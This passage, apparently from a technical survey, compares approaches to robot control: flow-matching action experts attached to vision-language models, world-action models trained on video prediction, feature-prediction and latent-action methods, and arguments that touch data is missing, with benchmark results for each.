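A second group of researchers uses the vision-language model (VLM) to understand the scene and a separate network to generate the movement. Joint angles vary continuously, a robot may need 50 commands a second, and there are often several correct ways to do a task. Discrete tokens limit precision, and generating them one at a time through a large network is slow. These researchers therefore attach a smaller network, called an action expert, to the VLM. It takes the VLM's features as input and outputs continuous numbers. Kadam and Parsa describe action experts that use flow matching as the current default in leading systems.

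### Flow matching

The simplest way to get continuous numbers from a network is regression, where the network outputs one answer and training reduces its error. This fails when there are two good answers, as with the bottle that half the demonstrators pass on the left and half on the right. If the bottle is at position 0, the left-hand path at −1 and the right-hand path at +1, the answer with the smallest average squared error is 0, and the gripper hits the bottle. With flow matching, a network can output continuous numbers and still produce one of the two paths.

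1. Take a recorded action chunk A and draw random noise ε of the same size.
2. Pick a time τ between 0 and 1 and mix the two: A_τ = (1 − τ)A + τε.
3. Give the network the mixture, the time and the observation o, and train it to predict ε − A, the direction from the action to the noise.

The loss is the average of

‖v(A_τ, τ, o) − (ε − A)‖²

where v is the network's prediction, called the velocity. To generate an action, the robot starts from pure noise at τ = 1 and takes steps of size h in the opposite direction until τ reaches 0:

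A_(τ−h) = A_τ − h · v(A_τ, τ, o)

This is the notation of Gong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation*. (The π0 paper counts time the other way, and its printed target has the wrong sign for that direction.)

For the bottle, one can work out what a perfectly trained network would predict. If x is the current value, let m be the average of the two answers, weighted by how likely each is to have produced x. Then m = tanh(x(1 − τ)/τ²), and the velocity is (x − m)/τ. Starting from a noise value of 0.5 and taking four steps of 0.25 gives:

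| Time τ | Current value x | Weighted average m | Velocity v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.165 | 0.280 |
| 0.50 | 0.305 | 0.544 | −0.478 |
| 0.25 | 0.425 | 1.000 | −2.300 |
| 0.00 | 1.000 | | |

The gripper passes on the right. The same steps end at −1 if they start from −0.5, so the random starting value determines which side the gripper takes. The network still averages, but only over answers that fit the current value. At first both answers fit equally well, so the first step heads for the bottle. As the noise shrinks, one side becomes far more likely than the other.

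A single step of size 1 would end at 0 from any starting value, which again causes the collision. Flow matching therefore needs several steps when there is more than one answer, and π0 takes ten. Black and colleagues also train π0 more often on very noisy mixtures. They reason that camera images and an instruction constrain the right action much more tightly than a caption constrains a picture, so there is more to learn from those mixtures.

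### How π0's action expert reads the backbone

π0 consists of a three-billion-parameter VLM, called the backbone, and an action expert with 300 million parameters that starts from random weights. Both have 18 layers, but the expert's vectors are half as long. Images and text pass through the backbone's weights, while the robot's state and the 50 noisy actions pass through the expert's.

The two sets of weights interact only through attention. In every layer, each action token attends to the image and text tokens. It also attends to the other 49 actions, earlier and later, so the network can shape the movement as a whole. π0's mask keeps the backbone's tokens from attending to the actions, so the robot computes the backbone's keys and values once and reuses them in all ten steps.

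This arrangement makes the repeated steps fast. With three cameras and a consumer graphics card, encoding the images takes 14 milliseconds, one pass through the backbone takes 32, and all ten passes through the expert take 27, for a total of 73 milliseconds per chunk.

After pretraining, π0 folded shirts and cleared simple tables almost perfectly. It far outscored OpenVLA trained on the same data, even when Black and colleagues cut π0's training from 700,000 steps to 160,000. But OpenVLA also lacked action chunks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of continuous actions. π0 with FAST tokens later matched the original, which suggests that much of the gap came from other differences. The best-supported advantage of the action expert is its speed.

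### GR00T N1 and OpenVLA-OFT

Some designs separate the two networks further than π0 does. Nvidia's humanoid model GR00T N1 couples a slow VLM ("System 2") with a fast action module ("System 1"), and the two are trained together. Kadam and Parsa distinguish it from π0 by how the networks connect: π0's action expert attends to the VLM's tokens in every layer, whereas a two-system model passes latent features from one network to the other. The action module can then run at its own rate, but it depends on what those features contain.

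OpenVLA-OFT returns to regression, predicting all the numbers in a chunk of actions in one parallel pass. Training minimises their absolute error. According to Kadam and Parsa, this recipe raised OpenVLA's average on the LIBERO benchmark from 76.5% to 97.1% and increased its throughput 26-fold.

The bottle example helps explain how regression can do so well. The median, not the mean, minimises absolute error. If 60% of demonstrators pass on the right, the median is +1, which is a safe path. An answer of 0 scores as well as any other value between −1 and +1 only if the demonstrators split exactly in half. LIBERO's demonstrations may also contain few such choices between two paths.

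Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. They retrained a slightly modified OpenVLA-OFT on Physical Intelligence's data and tested it on clearing tables. It was fast and followed instructions well, but had the lowest overall score of the models they compared. On LIBERO's long tasks, however, they list OpenVLA-OFT at 94.5%, well above π0 (85.2%) and their own new model (85.8%). A model's LIBERO ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well it clears real tables.

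RoboDojo, a harder simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for two-armed robots, separates the designs more clearly. Gong and colleagues list success rates of 0.02% for OpenVLA-OFT, 1.31% for GR00T N1.7, 1.53% for π0 and 6.91% for π0.5. π0 and π0.5 both use flow matching with an action expert, so the gap between them probably comes from data and training.

### Does the action expert damage the backbone?

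The main objection to this approach is that training the action expert also changes the VLM weights that encode what the VLM learned from the web. The action expert starts with random weights, so its early errors are large and uninformative, and the gradients from those errors flow back into the VLM through the attention steps. Driess and colleagues, who also work at Physical Intelligence, argue that this made π0 slow to train and poor at following instructions. When told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of trash instead.

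Freezing the backbone would protect its knowledge, but robots with a frozen backbone scored 0%. VLMs haven't been trained on robot data, and their features don't contain the information needed to generate actions. The backbone has to learn about movement from some other signal.

Knowledge insulation provides that signal with discrete tokens. The backbone learns to predict FAST action tokens, along with captions, answers to questions about images and other text. At the same time, the expert learns to generate continuous actions by flow matching. In the attention step, the output for the expert's tokens is

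P_ab · sg[V_b] + P_aa · V_a

where V_b and V_a are the values from the backbone and the expert, and P_ab and P_aa are the weights with which action tokens attend to each. The stop-gradient, sg, lets the expert read the backbone's values without changing them. The same operation applies to the backbone's keys. A mask also prevents the expert from attending to the FAST tokens, since it could otherwise copy the answer. At run time the robot uses only the expert.

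The clearest effect was on training speed. On table clearing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new model to reach a similar score. Training on both kinds of action takes about 20% more computation per step, so the new model's total was roughly a sixth of π0's. π0 with FAST tokens learned as quickly as the new model, but it took twice as long to clear the table because it generates actions slowly.

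The insulated model also followed instructions better than π0. When the task was to put named objects in a drawer in an unfamiliar setting, removing the stop-gradient made the model worse at following instructions. A model that generated continuous actions with the backbone's own weights, and so added few randomly initialised ones, also followed instructions better than π0, which supports the explanation.

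Models trained without the stop-gradient could also follow instructions well when their training included enough general image and text data. The evidence that the insulated model performs better overall is weaker, with ten episodes per task. On DROID, it scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0 with FAST 0.45, each with a margin of 0.09, so the ranges overlap. Driess and colleagues say that instruction following remains far from perfect, probably because the image alone is often enough to predict the task in the training data.

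### π0.5 in unseen homes

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a model with discrete actions first and added continuous actions later. For the first 280,000 steps, π0.5 was an ordinary next-token predictor, with FAST tokens for actions. The team then added an action expert and trained for another 80,000 steps on both next-token prediction and flow matching. On the robot, the model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movement for it by flow matching.

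The robots had two arms and moved on wheels. Only about 400 hours of data came from such robots doing housework, in about 100 homes. In the first training stage, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including stationary arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and the web.

The team tested π0.5 in the kitchens and bedrooms of three homes that were not in the training data, with ten attempts per task. It put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and most tasks took two to five minutes. This was a harder test than the usual laboratory scenes because the rooms, furniture and objects were all new.

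The team varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104, kept the number of distinct training samples the same, and tested the models in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test homes. A model trained on data from the test homes but without the other data sources did much worse.

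The next experiment removed one source at a time and tested each model on four household tasks, with ten attempts per task. Performance fell significantly without the data from fixed arms in other homes. It also fell without the laboratory data from other robots, and fell further without both. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to overall success, but it made the model significantly worse at picking out kinds of objects that the robot data didn't include.

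These results limit the claims one can make for web knowledge in control, but they don't show that it is useless. With only forty attempts per model, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. More importantly, every version started from a VLM that had already trained on web data, so the experiment measures only the value of *continuing* that training. Data from other robots contributed more to the physical part of the tasks, though web data did help with recognising an unfamiliar object by name.

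### How the two approaches have merged

By late 2026, many developers used discrete tokens to train the backbone and continuous generation to run the robot. According to *LabVLA* (2026), which presents a model for laboratory work, attaching a flow-matching module directly to a general VLM makes training unstable because the VLM has never learned what actions mean. LabVLA's backbone therefore learns to predict FAST tokens first.

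*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, follows the same order on a larger scale. The team first trained a four-billion-parameter VLM on FAST tokens and image-and-text data for 500,000 steps. It then discarded the action tokens, because converting movements into tokens introduces errors, and attached a new flow-matching module. The robot data cover 15,060 hours and 12 kinds of robot body. The VLM kept learning in the second stage, but at a lower rate than the new module, which protects it less strictly than a stop-gradient would.

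The model succeeded in 93.6% of attempts on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, compared with 93.3% for the next best model, a gap within the margin of error for 10,000 attempts. On RoboDojo, a version with added memory of recent movement scored 15.73%, while the best VLA scored 34.97%. In RoboDojo's tests of open-ended instructions, it scored only 3.83% and sometimes repeated familiar movements instead of following the instruction, such as grasping a box when told to align blocks. These scores reflect the whole recipe, so they don't show how much the discrete stage contributed.

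The Meituan team trained their model and π0.5 on the same task data, then compared them on real robots. Neither could fold a garment after learning from successful demonstrations alone. Both improved substantially once the data included human corrections of the robot's mistakes, which a better way of generating actions doesn't supply by itself.

Researchers still disagree about whether the action module's gradients should reach the backbone. *CogACT2* (2026) describes a flow-matching model that lets them through, whereas knowledge insulation blocks them. Other work changes the flow-matching method itself. *DFM-VLA* (2026) applies it to discrete tokens, so a model can revise a whole sequence several times instead of committing to each token in turn. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) starts the flow from the robot's most recent actions rather than random noise, partly because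 repeated passes through an action expert take time.

JADE, the model that Gong and colleagues built on π0.5, changes the division of labour more deeply. In π0 and π0.5, the backbone finishes its work before any action exists, and the expert reads the same features at every step. In JADE, the backbone examines each draft of the movement:

1. A separate encoder compresses the current noisy action chunk into eight short vectors.
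2. The VLM processes these vectors together with the stored features of the images and instruction.
3. The action expert reads the result and takes the next step, and the cycle repeats.

The VLM also learns to predict the vectors of the finished action from those of the noisy one, which trains it directly on movement. The flow-matching gradients reach the VLM as well.

JADE raised π0.5's success rate on RoboDojo from 6.91% to 12.67%. In four tasks on a real two-armed robot, it succeeded in 70.0% of attempts, compared with 49.2% for π0.5. Both models had the same training data, and with 120 attempts each, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. JADE averaged 66.9% on RoboTwin 2.0, but this is not comparable with Meituan's 93.6%, because Meituan's training data included 500 demonstrations per task in randomised scenes. JADE trained only on tidy scenes, although half its tests used randomised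 ones.

To check whether the benefit came from reading the draft, the researchers trained a version in which the VLM instead received eight learned vectors that carried no information about the current action. It reached 9.66% on RoboDojo. The extra processing and training therefore explain part of JADE's improvement, and access to the draft explains the rest. In a second test, the researchers computed the finished model's VLM guidance only once, from the initial noise. Success on ten selected tasks fell from 15.0% to 11.9%. This drop is harder to interpret because the model had trained with guidance that changed at every step.

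JADE takes 203 milliseconds per chunk when the VLM is involved in all ten steps, compared with about 74 for π0.5. With two steps, JADE takes 78 milliseconds and succeeds in 9.67% of RoboDojo attempts, a higher rate than π0.5 achieves with ten.

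## The case for learning from video prediction

A VLA can identify an unfamiliar brand of drink because its VLM learned from captioned web images. But still images show little about how a shoelace comes loose when someone pulls its ends. A third group of researchers therefore builds world-action models (WAMs) on video generators, which have already learned from web video how hands and objects move. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that VLM pretraining covers what to do but not how to move, so a VLA can't untie a shoelace unless its robot data include that skill.

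If that is right, video prediction should also reduce the need for robot data. Recordings with motor commands are scarce and expensive, whereas video is plentiful. A model would then need robot data only to learn which commands produce a given visible movement.

### How a video model produces actions

Raw video contains too many numbers for a generator to predict directly, so a video autoencoder compresses it first. An encoder network turns a clip x into a smaller grid of vectors z, called latents, and a decoder D turns the latents back into a clip. In the most common kind, the variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the grid. Training then draws z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise, and minimises

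L = ‖x − D(z)‖² + β · KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second measures how far each latent's distribution is from a standard bell curve. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A small β lets the latents carry information about the clip but keeps them in one compact region, where neighbouring points decode to similar clips. If a generator then produces a slightly wrong latent, it usually still decodes to a plausible picture.

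The generator learns to predict the latents of future frames from past frames and a text description, often by flow matching, the method π0 also uses to generate actions. The decoder is needed only for viewing the predicted video.

To get from video to movement, one can split the prediction into two factors:

p(o′, A | o, ℓ, q) = p(o′ | o, ℓ, q) · p(A | o, o′, q)

Here o stands for the images so far, o′ for the future images, A for the action chunk, ℓ for the instruction and q for the robot's state. The first factor is video prediction, which a model can learn from any video with a description. The second is inverse dynamics, working out the commands that lead from the present images to the future ones. Learning it requires robot data, but the instruction doesn't appear in this factor, so a recording of a gripper closing on a sponge can also help with a task about cups. This split is the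 main theoretical reason to expect WAMs to need less robot data. It also implies a limit, because the future images contain no information about commands without a visible effect, such as gripping harder.

Designs differ in how closely they connect predicting video with choosing actions. UniPi (2023) generated a video of the whole task, and a separate network then inferred the actions between neighbouring frames. Video Prediction Policy (2024) feeds the video generator's internal features to an action network without first producing a finished video. In Cosmos Policy (2026), the video generator produces actions, future images and an estimate of how well the task will go in one process, so the robot can also compare possible plans. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that the field has moved to such joint designs. In a cascade like UniPi, the action network only receives predicted frames,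 whereas in a joint design the part that chooses actions is also trained on errors in predicting the world.

### DreamZero

Ye and colleagues at Nvidia presented DreamZero, a large test of the joint design, in February 2026. They started from Wan2.1, an image-to-video generator with 14 billion parameters, and added small networks to encode the robot's state and to encode and decode its actions. They kept the autoencoder frozen and trained the generator on about 500 hours of remote-controlled work by the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot.

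The recordings come from 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. After recording 50 episodes of a task, operators dropped it and had to propose new ones, so the data are varied, with little repetition.

DreamZero works in chunks of 1.6 seconds. Each chunk contains eight video frames, which the autoencoder compresses to two latent frames, and 48 actions. It generates frames and actions by flow matching. During training, both receive the same level of noise, and the network also takes in the earlier chunks, the instruction and the robot's state. On the robot, DreamZero runs in a loop:

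1. The model encodes the recent camera images, up to 6.6 seconds of them, and stores the result as context.
2. It starts from noise and generates the next two latent frames and 48 actions together.
3. The robot begins to carry out the actions.
4. The model discards the frames it predicted and adds the real camera images to its context.
5. It generates the next chunk while the robot is still moving.

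Step 4 addresses a well-known weakness of video generators, which build on their earlier mistakes when they continue from their own output. DreamZero instead starts each chunk from what really happened. A wrong prediction can still spoil the current chunk, and Ye and colleagues trace most of DreamZero's failures to the robot following incorrect predicted videos.

An unoptimised version of DreamZero takes 5.7 seconds per chunk on one GPU. Optimisations cut this to 350 milliseconds, mainly by splitting the work between two GPUs, reusing calculations that barely change between steps, and lowering numerical precision. A variant called DreamZero-Flash learns to produce clean actions while the video is still mostly noise, so it needs only one generation step. It takes 150 milliseconds, or about 7 Hz, on two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre processors, whereas VLAs can run at over 20 Hz on consumer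 graphics cards. On table clearing, the four-step version completed 83% of the task on average and Flash completed 74%. The standard errors are 6 and 10 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The main tests used rooms and objects that were not in the training data. The "unseen" tasks also required new movements, such as ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. Scores are average task progress, which gives credit for partly completed tasks.

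| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA with robot pretraining | VLAs without robot pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks seen in training | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near 0% |
| AgiBot, unseen tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% | Under 1% |
| Franka arm, unseen tasks | 49% | 33% | Not reported |

On the unseen tasks, the pretrained VLAs often tried to grasp an object whatever the instruction was. DreamZero did well at removing a hat from a mannequin (85.7%) and shaking hands (59.2%).

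The Franka results are weaker evidence. For these tests, DreamZero was trained on the DROID dataset and fully completed 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), compared with 5 (12.5%) for GR00T N1.6 and 3 (7.5%) for π0.5.

### How fair the comparison was

For the AgiBot tests, both VLAs trained on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero, with the same batch size and number of steps. The pretrained versions had also learned from thousands of hours of data from other robots. GR00T is Nvidia's own model, so it is less likely to be an accidentally weak baseline. But on the Franka arm, the team used the public version of π0.5 without matching its training to DreamZero's.

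Some choices favoured DreamZero. The models were trained for the same number of steps, but each step used more computation for DreamZero because it trains 14 billion parameters to predict video as well as actions. The team also collected varied data because it hypothesised that WAMs can learn from it and VLAs can't. When the models were trained further on 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations of a single task, DreamZero was clearly better at packing fruit but comparable to the pretrained VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables. Its advantage therefore seems to be largest when the robot data contain few repeated examples.

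To check whether size explained the gap, Ye and colleagues built larger VLAs by attaching action modules to the first half of the layers of bigger VLMs. These VLAs scored 0% on easy pick-and-place tasks at both 5 and 14 billion parameters, while DreamZero scored 21% and 50% at the same sizes. Size alone clearly isn't enough, but the test doesn't show what a good 14-billion-parameter VLA could do. These runs used an eighth as many training examples as the main ones, and a VLA built from half a VLM is a poor substitute for a well-tuned one.

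In the same series of tests, DreamZero scored 50% after training on 500 hours of varied data, but 33% after 500 hours of repetitive data.

### Adapting to another robot

Ye and colleagues next trained the AgiBot model on just 55 recordings from another robot, the YAM. The recordings cover 11 tasks and last about 30 minutes in total. The adapted model could still follow instructions to pick and place objects that did not appear in those recordings, including pumpkins and teddy bears. This is promising, but the team reports no success rate for this test and no comparison with a VLA. Both robots also have two arms with similar grippers, so the new body was not very different.

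A related experiment used video without motor commands. Adding 20 minutes of video of the YAM robot performing nine of the unseen tasks raised the AgiBot's progress on them from 38.3% to 55.4%, and 12 minutes of human video had a similar effect. The standard errors were 7.6 and 9.5 points, so the YAM gain could be due to chance.

### Does more video reduce the need for robot data?

*ZimaBlue* (2026), from Joy Future Academy, tests this more directly by varying the amount of video. The model succeeded in 36.1% of attempts at new tasks when trained only on 300 hours of data from the target robot. Adding data from other robots, for a total of 6,000 hours, raised this to 46.1%. Pretraining on 60,000 hours of video, much of it filmed by people from a first-person view, raised it to 66.9%, and 120,000 hours raised it to 77.8%. The steady rise is good evidence that video helps with tasks missing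 from the robot data, although more data also meant more training.

On RoboCasa365, a simulated household benchmark, ZimaBlue beat every model in its comparison except Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA trained on 100,000 hours of real-robot data. Training on video can evidently make up for a lot of missing robot data, but a VLA trained on enough robot data remains competitive.

ZimaBlue's developers also object to DreamZero's approach of building on a general video generator. Web video includes animation, special effects and edited cuts that don't follow physical laws, and general generators learn to make clips that look plausible. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* cites evidence that the physical understanding of leading generators is poor and unrelated to how realistic their videos look. ZimaBlue therefore learns from video of people and robots handling things. A small action module reuses features from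 its five-billion-parameter video model, which allows control at 30 Hz on one consumer graphics card.

Ye and colleagues also expect DreamZero to struggle with tasks that require sub-centimetre accuracy, such as inserting a key, although they point to promising results from Cosmos Policy on tasks with millimetre tolerances.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

A pixel-based generator has to predict the wood grain of the table as well as the position of the cup. Some researchers instead train models to predict the features that an encoder would compute from the future frames. The best-known design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass, where a model that predicts pixels has to model the unpredictable position of every blade as well as the predictable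 path of a moving object.

The design has an obvious failure, which researchers call collapse. If the encoder gives every frame the same features, the prediction is always right and the features are useless. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, guards against this by making the prediction target a slowly changing copy of the encoder. Its training loss is

‖P(m, E(x)) − sg[Ē(y)]‖₁

where y is a video clip, x is the same clip with patches removed, and m marks the missing positions. E is the encoder, P the predictor, and Ē a copy whose weights are a running average of the encoder's. The stop-gradient, sg, keeps training from moving the target towards the prediction.

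Assran and colleagues trained a billion-parameter encoder this way on more than a million hours of web video. They then froze it and trained a smaller network on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings to predict how a robot arm's movement changes the encoder's features. The recordings included failures and had no task descriptions, but they contained the arm's positions, which the team used to compute the actions.

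This model does not output actions itself. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the robot searches for actions a₁ to a_T whose predicted result has features close to those of the goal, z_g. It minimises

‖P(a₁ … a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s is the arm's current state and z the features of the current image. The search samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones around them, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

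In two laboratories that were not in the training data, this method used a single camera to bring the gripper within 4 cm of its target in three reaching tests. The robots could also grasp and move unfamiliar objects. These results are impressive for 62 hours of robot data, but the robot had considerable help. For picking and placing, it received two intermediate goal pictures as well as the final one, and the program switched to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. Ye and colleagues object that searching at every decision would make real-time control difficult.

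### Feature prediction as a training signal

A policy can avoid the search by using feature prediction only during training. *VLA-JEPA* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a VLM the current images, the instruction and extra learnable tokens. A second network predicts the features of future frames from the current features and the VLM's output at those tokens, so the VLM must encode how the scene is about to change. On robot data, the model also learns to generate actions by flow matching.

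VLA-JEPA scored 97.2% on LIBERO, and 96.1% when trained without the 220,000 human videos. With 2,000 attempts each, that gap is about equal to the margin of error, so the LIBERO results are weak evidence that the videos helped.

Others connect prediction and action more closely. *LaWAM* (2026) predicts the features of a future image and gives them to its action expert as a subgoal. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) uses feature prediction to train the same backbone that generates the actions.

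*Orca* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, suggests that training on video prediction can supply information that ordinary VLMs lack. Driess and colleagues found that robots with a frozen VLM backbone scored 0%. Orca's developers first trained a VLM to predict the features of neighbouring frames and of events described in text. They then froze it and trained only an action module and a small adapter, using 200 recordings for each of five tasks. They report better results than specialised models of similar size. The robots and tasks differed from those of Driess and colleagues, so this is only indirect evidence.

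### What each kind of prediction keeps and loses

In October 2026, two teams published different models under the same name, LeWAM. Both predict features and actions together. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, compared their LeWAM with models of about the same size (roughly 41 million parameters) on six simulated tasks. They added moving distractors to the scenes, such as grey boxes unrelated to the task, and tested how well a linear formula could recover different facts from each model's latents. A score of 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means none.

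| What the model learns to predict | Positions of robot and objects | Positions of distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed pixels and actions (Cosmos Policy's architecture, scaled down) | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Features only (LeWM, an earlier JEPA model) | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Features and actions (LeWAM) | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Models trained to predict pixels encoded the distractors almost as accurately as the things relevant to the task. Models trained to predict features ignored the distractors but also lost useful information. Training on actions as well recovered most of that information, presumably because predicting the right movement requires information about where the gripper and objects are.

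Recovery was incomplete in some tasks. In cube lifting, LeWAM scored 0.42 on the linear test for the positions of the robot and object, while the pixel-based model scored 0.56. In another task, Hegde and colleagues trained a decoder to draw pictures from LeWAM's features, and a T-shaped block appeared in the right place but its rotation was blurred. A robot needs that kind of detail to insert a plug. Still, LeWAM lifted the cube in 94% of attempts, so a low score on the linear test doesn't always mean that a policy will fail.

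LeWAM's policy only matched an ordinary flow-matching policy that used the same encoder but did not predict the future, and the pixel-based model's policy did slightly worse. Prediction helped when the robot used the model to plan, but this depended on the planning method. Searching over raw actions reduced success to between 3% and 8% for every model, because the search found actions whose results the model predicted wrongly. Searching only among actions the policy might generate improved average performance. These models were small and had no web pretraining, so the experiment barely tests DreamZero's main claim.

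The other LeWAM has just 17 million parameters. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.5% success in ten simulated environments where the robot had to reach a state shown in a picture, compared with 50.9% for LeWM. It also reports that action training helps prevent collapse. Without the usual safeguard, LeWM's features lost all the information the researchers tested for in a block-pushing task, while LeWAM's kept most of it.

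On a real robot, Fu and colleagues' model, LeWAM, succeeded in 30 of 90 attempts, compared with 26 for π0.5 and 35 for Diffusion Policy, an older method without a world model. These results are too close to rank the three. LeWAM needed one-thirteenth as much computation as π0.5 per action chunk, but Fu and colleagues train it separately for each task and without language instructions.

### Latent actions

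Video can also teach a policy without any prediction of the future at run time, if something stands in for the missing motor commands. A latent action is a short learned code for what changed between two frames. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SALA*, describe the usual method:

1. An encoder looks at the current frame and a later one, and outputs a code for the change.
2. A bottleneck, often vector quantisation, limits how much information the code can hold.
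3. A decoder receives the current frame and the code, and reconstructs the later frame or its features.

After training, the encoder can label any video with codes. A VLA learns to predict these codes from the current image and an instruction, then learns from a smaller set of robot recordings to turn them into real actions. LAPA and UniVLA both follow this approach. According to Kadam and Parsa, LAPA was trained on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, and UniVLA on the first-person videos of Ego4D. UniVLA reconstructs image features rather than pixels, and is designed to separate task-related changes from other changes.

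The main objection is that the codes may describe the wrong change. Eight tokens from a codebook of 256 entries hold at most 64 bits, while a small colour image holds over a million, so the encoder has to be selective. Suppose a head-mounted camera turns slightly while the person's fingers close on a cup. The turn changes every pixel and adds 0.010 to the average squared error. The grasp changes only 2% of the pixels, though by more, and adds 0.002. Encoding the turn reduces the error five times as much as encoding the grasp, so training pushes the encoder to record the turn, even though a robot needs to learn the grasp.

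Sun and colleagues add that lighting and background changes can dominate the codes in the same way. They also warn of leakage, which can occur because the encoder receives the later frame and can store a compressed copy of it instead of information about how the scene changed. VLA-JEPA rules out this shortcut by never giving the VLM future frames. On LIBERO, Sun and colleagues list LAPA at 65.7% and UniVLA at 95.2%. The two differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the quality of their codes, but UniVLA's score shows that latent actions can support a strong policy.

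Jin and colleagues see a related problem in transfer from people to robots. Reconstruction never requires a person grasping a cup and a robot grasping a cup to have similar codes, and in practice codes tend to cluster by scene. SALA adds two training signals. First, a decoder must reconstruct the robot's real actions from its codes. Second, written descriptions determine which human and robot clips belong together. For human clip i and robot clip j, the extra loss is the average over i of

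CE(softmaxⱼ(s_text(i, j)), softmaxⱼ(s_code(i, j)))

where s_text is the similarity of the two descriptions, s_code the similarity of the two codes, and CE the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. A clip of someone grasping a cup is thus drawn towards robot clips of grasping a bottle more than towards clips of putting a cup down. Only the human codes move, since the robot codes are tied to real motor commands.

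The team tested SALA on a real robot with two 22-joint hands. Adding videos of people doing the same four tasks raised average success from 53.75% to 72.5%, with the number of robot demonstrations kept fixed. This is good evidence that latent actions can carry useful information from people to robots. However, SALA's tokeniser still needs some of the labels that the method was meant to avoid, namely motor commands for the robot clips and descriptions for some of the human clips. The policy can afterwards learn from videos that have neither.

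## The case that touch, force and sound are missing

A video of someone tightening a lid shows how the hand moves but not how hard it grips, and the fingers often hide the point of contact. A fourth group of researchers argues that dexterity depends on this information, and that more video or better action tokens can't supply it.

### Brooks: touch has no archive

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, makes this case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He mainly criticises Figure and Tesla, which make humanoid robots and plan to teach them manual skills from video of people at work.

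Brooks begins by arguing that learning from raw data succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to encode them. Speech recognisers start from short frames of sound split into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together, and language models start from pieces of written words. This history is fair, but models now need less built-in structure. The patch-based image encoders in today's VLAs, for example, assume less about pictures than the convolutional networks he describes.

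Brooks argues that nobody has developed a standard way to record touch, send it and replay it. That is still largely true. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), who added touch to a VLA in *AT-VLA*, note that open robot datasets rarely include it. But collections of touch data are growing. *TouchScale* (2026) provides 500 hours of human vision and touch, and the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) mentions collections of over 10,000 hours from hand-held grippers with fingertip sensors. These recordings are crude compared with human touch. Brooks cites an estimate that the hand's hairless skin has 17,000 pressure receptors, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip.

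Brooks's evidence that dexterity needs touch includes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. But the films show only one person, who had learned the task with touch, and she still succeeded without it. A reader objected that a robot that never had touch might learn to rely on other cues. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against using ordinary colour cameras as the sole source of information. His better example is reaching into a bag to find an object by feel, because a camera provides no useful information there.

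Brooks also doubts that robots should learn to map current observations directly to actions. He suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. *VLA-Touch* (2025) gives this some support. It uses touch both to plan the steps of a task and to refine the movements. It succeeded in 28 of 60 attempts, compared with 16 without touch in planning and 15 without touch in refining movements.

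Brooks predicts that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the wider problem "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. In a mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks kept his forecast that dexterous robot hands won't be generally available before 2030.

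### Goldberg: the data gap

In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data that train a large VLM. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of data. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that investors will wait that long.

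The one-year figure is out of date. Xiaomi-Robotics-1's 100,000 hours of robot data amount to 11.4 years, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 9,000. The ratio is also a poor guide to when robots will become useful, because it assumes that they need as much robot data as VLMs need text and images. A VLA starts from a trained VLM, and π0.5 could do housework in unfamiliar homes with far less robot data than that. The ratio matters more for touch, because a VLM's pretraining includes no touch data for the VLA to build on.

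Goldberg doubts that simulation or web video can fill the gap. He writes that simulation works for walking and flying, but in manipulation an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from it.

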